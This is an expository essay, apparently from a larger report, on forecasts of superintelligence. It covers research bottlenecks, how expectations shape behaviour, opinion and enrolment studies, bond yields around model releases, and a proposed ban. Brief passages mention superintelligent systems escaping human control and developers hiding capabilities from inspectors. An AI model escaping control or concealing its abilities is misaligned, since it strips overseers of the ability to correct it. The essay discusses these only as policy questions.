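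Both conditions matter. A million researchers who share one set of computers may spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and programming and four for running experiments. If AI eliminates the first six weeks, the project still takes four, and adding researchers doesn't help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Researchers might learn to get more from each experiment, but nobody knows how much more, and attempts to estimate how far extra researchers can replace computing have been inconclusive.

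InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the signatories say hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent the explosion. It also notes that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed in a personal capacity.

### A tipping point for some abilities

The feedback loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses, whereas Good's machine was better than people at everything and the simple model has a single capability, A. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow part, which improves algorithms, and a broad part, which affects the wider economy. The narrow part could accelerate while the broad part hardly changed. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration of everything, and expect it mainly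 in fields where a computer can check the work, such as programming, mathematics and games.

Reed (2026) makes a related case in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He observes that AI companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, and he disputes the common inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after they automate AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An automated laboratory that tries to raise benchmark scores may get very good at that specific task.

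A narrow acceleration could also end quickly. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using half of the computation, and AI can improve only the second. Reducing that step's computation to almost nothing would halve the total, and further improvements to it would then save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". At first, a growth spurt would look the same from outside as an explosion.

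But progress in one area can spill over into others. An automated laboratory that was only trying to raise test scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI recently became very good at, because both reward persistence in trying many easy ideas. His comparison supports a rapid gain in AI research, but provides little evidence about medicine or management. If abilities accelerate separately, they may have different tipping points, and some may have none.

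The speed of a change doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. The joint paper warns that superintelligent systems could irreversibly escape human control, and that a company or country could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Marcus replies that people can still shut present systems off, and that they keep them running mainly out of greed. He is right about present systems. But a shutdown would be hardest to arrange when it was most needed, because a company that believed it was weeks from a decisive lead would have the strongest reason to continue.

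## Does talk of a tipping point change what the public expects?

People act on what they expect, so a predicted tipping point can affect what they do even if it never comes. A teenager who thinks machines will soon write all software may decide not to study programming.

### How a forecast can change what it predicts

In 2006 the sociologists Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente described a "sociology of expectations". Statements about a technology's future attract money, staff and political support, and also create obligations. An engineer who promises a result to get a grant has to try to deliver it, and rivals who hear the promise may feel they have to compete. The usual example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers planned their research around the next doubling, which helped it happen on time. *World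 Making for a Future with Sentient AI* extends the idea to the public, whose picture of the future affects culture, design and policy. It notes, however, that researchers have rarely studied what ordinary people expect of AI.

A forecast can also lead people to act in ways that make it wrong. If students avoid computer science because they expect no jobs in it, employers may run short of programmers and have to pay them more.

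A simple equation covers both cases:

q = a + b × p

Here p is the chance people assign to an event, q is the chance that results from their behaviour, a is the chance if nobody expected the event, and b is how many percentage points q rises for each point that p rises. Suppose that a is 10 per cent and b is 0.5. A forecaster who convinces everyone that the chance is 60 per cent raises the actual chance from 10 to 40 per cent. The forecast makes the event four times as likely but is still too high. Only a forecast of 20 per cent would be accurate after people had reacted to it.

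Now suppose alarm makes people slow the technology down, so that a is 60 per cent and b is −0.5. A forecast of 60 per cent then lowers the chance to 30 per cent. The forecast would later look alarmist, although it would have been correct if nobody had acted on it.

Nobody has measured b for superintelligence. It could be small, since money pays for chips and salaries but can't guarantee a discovery.

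### Distraction or preparation?

Critics think that b is large and that forecasters benefit. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025), O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which company heads repeat that superintelligence is coming, investors and researchers join them because it seems near, and people stop asking whether anyone should build it. He argues that the public meanwhile overlooks harms that AI already causes, such as software that times warehouse workers' every movement.

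O'Sullivan also thinks the usual forecast of five to twenty years is convenient because it is near enough to justify investment but far enough away to delay accountability. That fits many older predictions, but it fits the 2026 forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 much less well, since anyone can check those soon. A company can also profit from a forecast that turns out to be right, so a motive for making one is only a reason to examine the evidence.

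Rodriguez Louro and Rodger make a milder version of the complaint in The Conversation, warning that inflated claims distract from bias, governance and effects on jobs. O'Shaughnessy (2023) raised the idea before the present forecasts, pointing out in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that leaders have limited attention, money and political capital. When members of Congress questioned OpenAI's Sam Altman that year, he talked about hypothetical future systems and largely avoided privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also doubted that AI would keep improving so quickly. That doubt now looks mistaken, but his point about attention doesn't depend on it.

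In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) calls warnings of extinction an ideological distraction and claims that they lead the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He describes this effect as observable but doesn't test for it.

Others worry that people who hear nothing about a coming upheaval will prepare too late. Retraining programmes and new laws take years, so a government that waits for proof may run out of time. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of Swedish opinion, warns that if the public thinks drastic change is unlikely, society may invest too little in safety and governance. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. Its title suggests that a big enough danger deserves attention even if it is improbable.

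Both sides assume that talk of a tipping point changes what the public thinks. Researchers can test that by exposing some people to it and not others.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

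Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes within ten years and how large the impact of each would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. The first results in the top two rows come from the first study, and those in the other rows come from the second.

| Rating | Scale | First result | Repeat in third study |
|---|---|---|---|
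| AI could cause an existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if headlines had no effect. The third and largest study didn't reproduce the drop. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

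This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers care less about bias or job losses. But the critics mostly object to years of coverage and to how legislators spend their time. A reader can rate two dangers at 9 out of 10, but a committee has limited time, so a morning spent on extinction leaves less for warehouse surveillance. The experiments tested the claim only for individual readers, and it may still be true of institutions.

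Warning of extinction may also be a poor way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaigning organisations and tested messages to find effective ones, so independent researchers should repeat the work. If they are right, O'Sullivan overestimates how strongly superintelligence holds the public's attention, and people who want to use it to prompt preparation are relying on a weak message.

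### Does an earlier date cause more alarm?

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by a certain year, and only the year differed (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no forecast.

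Earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of any of the policies. If the groups were of equal size, the margin of error on a difference between two of them was about 0.11 standard deviations. An early date is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect, though a small one could have gone undetected.

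According to the university's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, a forecaster who names a very early date may persuade fewer people. But a result can be significant for one group and not for another even when the two groups differ little. The release also describes people as slightly more anxious when the date was closer, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result or with the article's abstract.

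These answers are two and a half years old. People who hear 2027 predicted today have used far better systems than were available in March 2024, and may find a close date easier to believe. But the gap between worry and support for policy existed before 2024. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) reported on three earlier experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation without increasing their support for preparing workers for it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies, although people widely expect it to transform the economy.

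Information can also calm people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed Americans and Germans and showed a randomly chosen group scientific findings on automation's likely effect on employment. That group became less worried, though the response depended on their prior beliefs. Information can therefore change expectations, but the experiments provide little evidence that an alarming date changes them much.

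### What the polls measure

Many Americans expected advanced AI to arrive soon even before ChatGPT. In a pilot survey for GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 44 per cent chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2027 and 62 per cent by 2037, which was earlier than experts predicted. Later warnings can't have created this expectation, though films and older forecasts may have.

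*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports an even earlier date from a 2023 national survey, in which the median forecast for AGI was two years away and 63 per cent of respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Yet the median forecast for both human-level AI and superintelligence was five years. Researchers usually treat AGI and human-level AI as nearly the same and expect superintelligence later, so many respondents must have understood the terms differently. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* cautions that opinions about AI are difficult to measure because the concept is varied and shifting.

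The Swedish results look very different. Only 28.4 per cent of respondents in *When Will AI Transform Society?* expected AGI, while 40.9 per cent expected mass unemployment. So at least some respondents expected machines to cause mass unemployment without becoming generally intelligent. Swedes may be more sceptical than Americans, but the question format matters too, because a person asked for a year has to assume that the event will happen.

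In the surveys by Arntz and colleagues, a majority also thought digital technology and automation were a major threat to overall employment, but only about a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. That could explain why general warnings change so little, since people who expect others to lose their jobs, rather than themselves, have less reason to retrain.

### What students say and what they do

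Choosing a degree is a better test of belief than answering a poll, because a student who is wrong loses years. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 16 per cent of 3,801 American students surveyed in October 2025 said they had already changed their major or field because of AI's potential impact. Another 42 per cent of bachelor's students and 56 per cent of students on two-year associate courses had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) puts this share at about 70 per cent in technology and vocational subjects. The students came from a panel that anyone could join, so they may not be typical.

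Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* notes that the survey didn't ask which direction students had moved. Fear of AI can push them toward AI or into other fields. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study at one university, most of the worried students learned new skills, and some felt they had to take AI courses. Others turned to biology, physics or business.

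Actual enrolment has changed much less than the survey suggests. Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, used records from 1,019 American colleges and measured how much of the work taught in each field can be done by language models. Between 2022–23 and 2025–26, enrolment fell by about 1.5 per cent for each step in exposure, where one step is roughly the difference between a skilled trade and computer science.

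The two findings can both be true. Suppose 16 of every 100 students change field because of AI, with 9 leaving exposed fields and 7 entering them. The exposed fields then lose a net two students. Some respondents may also have blamed AI for a change they would have made anyway. WCCB Charlotte's *College students are changing course in search of ‘AI-proof’ majors* quotes the remark that students change majors all the time, and according to its headline, nobody knows which majors are AI-proof.

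Computer science is the clear exception. Fortune (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information sciences at four-year colleges fell by 8.4 per cent in the year to spring 2026. Graduate enrolment had fallen by 14 per cent the previous autumn, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, while total enrolment in American higher education grew by 1 per cent.

Goldman Sachs analysts cited by Fortune think students may be adjusting faster than in the past because AI disruption is so prominent. That is plausible, but students did not avoid every subject exposed to AI. Economic Innovation Group found that engineering and business, which are also highly exposed, gained students between 2024 and 2025. Across all degrees, more exposed ones tended to grow more slowly, though the trend fell just short of statistical significance.

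Students may have reacted to the widely repeated claim that AI will replace programmers in particular, or they may equally have heard from older friends who couldn't find programming jobs. The Economic Innovation Group cites research by Morgan Frank and colleagues whose title states that jobs exposed to AI deteriorated before ChatGPT, so some of the decline in enrolment may have nothing to do with forecasts. Enrolment figures can't separate these causes.

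### Talk about AI and experience of using it

ChatGPT's release comes closer to a natural experiment because it surprised nearly everyone. In *This Time It's Different*, Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023) counted searches on Switzerland's national apprenticeship website, where young people look for three- or four-year training places in particular occupations. After adjusting for the time of year, holidays and each occupation's popularity, they found that searches fell by about 8 per cent after 30 November 2022. They found no fall in the weeks just before. The next table shows the change by type of work.

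| | Mainly manual | Mainly cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | −3% | −17% |
| Non-routine | −6% | −11% |

The pattern fits a fear of language models, since searches fell most for the office jobs that these models seemed most likely to take over. Searches are also closer to behaviour than any opinion poll, and earlier work linked a rise in searches for an occupation to more signed contracts the following year. But the search data end in June 2023, and a teenager who searches less may still choose the same apprenticeship.

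The study also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of talk about it. Swiss newspapers began writing about ChatGPT the day it was released, often with examples of work it could replace. Some teenagers may have tried the chatbot and drawn their own conclusions, while others may have only read the headlines.

An experiment can separate the two by giving the product to some people and not others. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students randomly given access to AI were 9.8 percentage points less likely to describe it as automation, meaning something that does the work in a person's place. Using AI may therefore make it seem less threatening, the opposite of what the Swiss searches would suggest if the product itself had caused the alarm. The evidence is thin, because the study had 196 students and, if access made no difference, chance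 would still produce a gap this large about one time in twelve.

*Adapting to AI* (Chuan, 2026) describes a registered trial that reverses the design. Everyone uses AI, and only the message differs. About 3,000 undergraduates at a large American university will use an interactive chart of occupations and talk to a chatbot. For half of them, both will provide information about how exposed each occupation is to AI. The other half will see the same occupations grouped alphabetically and get general careers advice. The researchers will then use official records to track the students' courses, majors and jobs, rather than their stated intentions. The trial runs until 2036, so its full results on careers may arrive after many of the forecast dates for superintelligence.

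## Has the expected upheaval guided money and policy, and has it arrived?

Investors act on their expectations much faster than students do, and their reactions show up in prices every trading day. If many investors expected superintelligence soon, the clearest sign should be in the interest rate on government bonds.

### Why interest rates should rise

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to kill everyone. When people save less, borrowers have to pay more. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

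r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people want to even out their spending over time. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1. With those values, if growth rises from 2 to 30 per cent a year, the real rate rises from 3 to 31 per cent.

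Share prices are a less reliable signal. The risk of extinction should lower them, but the prospect of rapid growth could move them either way, because it raises both expected profits and the interest rate at which investors discount those profits.

Real rates have risen, but by much less than that. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put it at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks that efforts to control inflation probably explain most of the rise since the pandemic, and that markets are not predicting 30 per cent growth within the next decade or two with strong confidence.

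The word "confidence" matters here. Suppose growth is 2 per cent a year for the next 20 years, and that there is some chance of 30 per cent growth in the ten years after that. With the same values of ρ and σ, the 30-year rate would be:

| Chance of the boom | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A bond's payout is worth little to people whom a boom has made immensely rich, so its price depends mostly on scenarios without a boom. A rate of 2.75 per cent is therefore strong evidence that investors do not consider a boom nearly certain. They could still give it a 10 per cent chance, since that would move interest rates by a third of a point, and many other things move rates by that much.

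Some data also support the link between growth and interest rates. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. But the periods they compared overlap, and no country in the data came close to growing at 30 per cent.

Investors could also be wrong, as superforecasters were about the mathematical olympiad. Chow and colleagues estimated that such a mistake would leave at least $1 trillion to be made in the market for American government debt alone. With that much money available, anyone convinced of an imminent boom has a strong reason to bet on higher rates, and everyone else has some reason to take investors' view seriously.

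### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates changed when news about AI arrived. They collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured how the yields on American government bonds changed from some weeks before each release to some weeks after. A bond's yield is the annual return to somebody who buys it at today's price, so the yield falls when the price rises.

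Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with dates drawn at random from the same years. They also split the releases by whether Metaculus's median forecast date for general AI moved earlier or later around the same time. The table shows how often random dates would give a result at least as extreme, after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

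| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 when the forecast moved earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 when the forecast moved later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

So yields fell mainly around releases that seemed to bring general AI closer. The result is weaker under a second test, which doesn't assume that companies choose release dates at random. For all releases, the first row's figures become 8 and 15 per cent.

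The effects of 30 releases in 38 months are also hard to separate. Each release's window covers 30 trading days on either side, so an average day falls within more than two windows, and the calculation has to assume that every release has the same effect. Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders get early access to new models, so the news may have leaked, but something unrelated to AI could also have moved yields. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date changed the results little, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made them statistically insignificant.

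### Good news with the wrong sign

The fall in yields is puzzling. If investors expected AI to bring rapid growth or extinction, good news about its progress should have raised yields.

In the simplest economic model, Andrews and Farboodi's results mean that each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (human extinction or an economy without scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total is about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme outcome.

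Neither total is believable. If investors had expected 2 per cent growth before ChatGPT, they would now expect about 0.5 per cent. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome could have fallen by 2.9 points only if it had been at least 2.9 per cent. That yearly chance amounts to about 59 per cent over 30 years, and it is hard to imagine bond traders in 2022 thinking extinction or unlimited abundance more likely than not. Andrews and Farboodi themselves consider the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several alternatives.

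In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Other people can end up with less to spend even as the economy booms, and they may be the ones whose saving determines the price of safe bonds.

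Chow and colleagues had considered a version of this objection in their essay and replied that asset prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth, so a newly rich minority's wish to spend would push rates up anyway. They added that 30 per cent growth would be impossible without benefits throughout the economy. The disagreement is about who sets the price of government bonds. If the new rich hold mostly shares, Maresca's answer looks at least as plausible. The rich might also save much of what they gain and buy bonds with some of it, which would lower yields even if everyone expected to be better off.

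Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) offer a different explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which is that faster growth makes the government's debt safer. They cite official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for ten years, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would have the opposite effect. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of American debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 points, though a note in the article implies a fall of 1 point. If the 0.7 figure is right, only about 0.013 points of extra growth would be needed to lower yields by 0.09 points, which is roughly the fall they report around 17 releases.

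This change in expectations is far more believable than the one the simplest model requires. But if investors thought the debt had become safer, insurance against an American default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of that. Kung, Lustig and Paron also point out that Congress could give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

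Adding more models makes the pattern harder to explain. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) studies 47 models, including 23 open-weight ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed-model releases and rose by about 0.1 around open ones. Across all releases, the change was roughly zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that pushed them back.

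Open models might have a different effect because many more firms can adapt them, and those firms may borrow to do so. But open and closed models use much the same technology, and Björkegren accepts that the equal and opposite effects could be due to an unlucky set of dates. Investors probably react to AI news in some way. It is unclear from the bond market whether they expect a transformation, and low real rates suggest that few expect one soon.

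### Spending on data centres

Companies' enormous spending on data centres doesn't prove that they believe in superintelligence, because ordinary profits can justify the same investment. Halperin says that people in San Francisco are investing tens of billions of dollars because they expect something like another industrial revolution, and some of them surely do. But a data centre that costs $10 billion and earns $2.5 billion a year after running costs repays its owner in four years, even if AI never gets any better.

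Halperin considers a boom like the dot-com boom of the late 1990s plausible, with a surge in growth and large profits for AI companies but nothing close to 30 per cent growth in the next five years. A company might also build data centres because it fears losing customers to a rival. Borrowing to build them matters to the interest-rate argument because it probably raises rates somewhat, whatever lenders believe about superintelligence.

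### A scenario that may have moved share prices

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as if from two years in the future. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI agents, the workers stop spending, and companies respond to weak sales by automating more. Output keeps rising, but hardly any of it reaches workers as wages. The essay calls this "ghost GDP".

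Share prices fell that week. According to Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), it may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The evidence that the essay contributed is mostly the timing. Wall Street had been through several AI-related sell-offs over the previous year, prompted by worries ranging from cheaper Chinese competition to an AI bubble, so nobody can tell how far prices would have fallen without it.

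*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a rebuttal published by the trading firm Citadel Securities as saying that the real crisis is ignorance of macroeconomics. Halperin objects that somebody must receive the income from what an economy produces. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers spend 90 per cent of their income and owners spend half of theirs, so together they spend 74. If workers receive only 20 units and owners receive the other 80, total consumer spending falls to 58. But overall demand falls only if nobody invests the extra 16 units saved, and lower interest rates would encourage firms and households to borrow them.

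A recession is still possible, because investment may not rise quickly enough, but automation does not necessarily cause demand to collapse. The essay also described very capable office software rather than superintelligence. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares moved around model releases much as they did around random dates. A vivid story may have affected share prices that week more than the release of a new model usually does.

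### An expected boom as a reason to cut interest rates

Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Federal Reserve governor Stephen Miran and Kevin Warsh, Donald Trump's choice to lead the Fed, have all cited the AI boom they expect as a reason to cut interest rates now. They expect AI to make workers more productive, which would lower firms' costs and therefore inflation. Krugman accepts that AI could lower costs but doesn't think this justifies lower rates.

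The weak point in their argument is timing. If people expect to be richer in five years, they may start spending more now, before firms can produce more. Companies building data centres are also already competing for electricity, equipment and builders. An expected boom can therefore raise inflation until the higher productivity arrives.

Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee makes a similar distinction in Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). In 1995, few people had fully recognised the productivity surge under way, so there was room for lower rates. By 1999, everybody knew about it and share prices reflected it. If 2026 is more like 1999, he argues, the Fed should be alert to inflation and more willing to raise rates. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, adds that new technology may raise the return on investment, and so the demand for capital, enough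 to require higher real rates.

Goolsbee's argument seems stronger, because few productivity booms can have had so much publicity in advance. In this dispute, an expectation about AI has clearly entered a policy debate before the predicted effect has appeared. It is harder to establish whether that expectation has changed any decision on interest rates, since Trump wanted lower rates anyway.

### Banning a machine that nobody has built

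Other people want governments to prevent or at least delay the expected transformation. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign. The statement has no legal force and doesn't oblige its signatories to do anything.

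Countries have come close to banning weapons that didn't exist yet, despite the objection that a treaty can't do this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, although no country had stationed any there, and a 1995 agreement banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had used them widely. A weapon is also easier to give up before any army depends on it.

These examples only partly answer the objection, because everyone knew what a nuclear weapon was. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop developers before they finished building it, and they might not know in advance which training run would produce it. Superintelligence also has no clear boundary, so an owner could argue that a system with a few remaining weaknesses fell outside the ban.

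A workable treaty would therefore have to restrict something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or the model's ability to break into computers. Computing power is easier to measure, but any fixed limit would become outdated because developers keep getting more from the same hardware. A limit on particular abilities would match the danger more closely, but it would require reliable tests that inspectors could run before a developer could hide what the system can do.

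### The economy so far

AI has improved much faster than the economy has changed. Noahpinion observes that an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, while employment in long-distance trucking is slightly higher than it was ten years ago. According to the same essay, most people use AI every day but still commute, sit in front of a computer and collect a salary. Employment has not suffered significant disruption, and productivity growth has been decent but not amazing.

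The Overshoot similarly finds that excitement about productivity comes more from expectations than from hard data. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president says of AI what the economist Robert Solow said of computers in 1987, that he sees it everywhere except in the aggregate productivity statistics. Computers did eventually show up in those statistics, in the surge that Goolsbee dates to the mid-1990s, so a delay of several years doesn't prove that a technology is unimportant.

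National totals can also hide large changes. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 1 per cent of all employees and a fifth of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by only 0.2 per cent. Productivity figures can hide large changes too. If AI doubled people's speed at tasks that take up 5 per cent of all working time, it would save 2.5 per cent of hours and raise output per hour by about 2.6 per cent. Spread over five years, that is roughly half a point a year, which would look like a run of fairly good years in the national accounts.

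People who accept that AI is very capable explain its modest effects in two main ways. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Noahpinion quotes, blames bottlenecks such as governance. If a new drug still needs years of trials and official approval, an AI that designs it in an afternoon saves little of the total time. On this account, the effects will grow as organisations remove the bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in "AI as Normal Technology".

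The other explanation is that extra intelligence itself brings diminishing returns. Chollet compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball, which eventually becomes so close to perfect that further improvement hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because much of the outcome depends on chance. The investor Clifford Sosin argues that a cleverer reasoner can do more with the known facts but still has to wait for new ones. These arguments are convincing about elections and less so about mathematics, where AI has kept solving problems that people could not.

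Even if they are right, Noahpinion lists ways in which AI could still raise productivity greatly without being much cleverer than a person. One is that companies can copy a model but not a skilled worker. AI could also help firms learn skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes extremely precise mirrors with techniques spread across so many employees that no one person could explain them all. Sensors and smart glasses could record what these workers do, and a model could look for the small habits that make a difference. This is still speculative. The gains would come more from memory, speed and the number of copies than from better judgement.

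Slow economic effects are therefore poor evidence about what AI can do, because even a very capable system has little effect where nobody uses it or where other steps hold up the work. They are better evidence against the idea that AI would transform the economy as soon as it beat people on difficult tests. Researchers could investigate why the effects are slow by following firms that have already reorganised their work around AI. If those firms pulled far ahead of otherwise similar competitors, bottlenecks elsewhere would be the more likely reason for the slow national figures. If they gained only a little, the limits would probably be in the AI systems or in the work itself.
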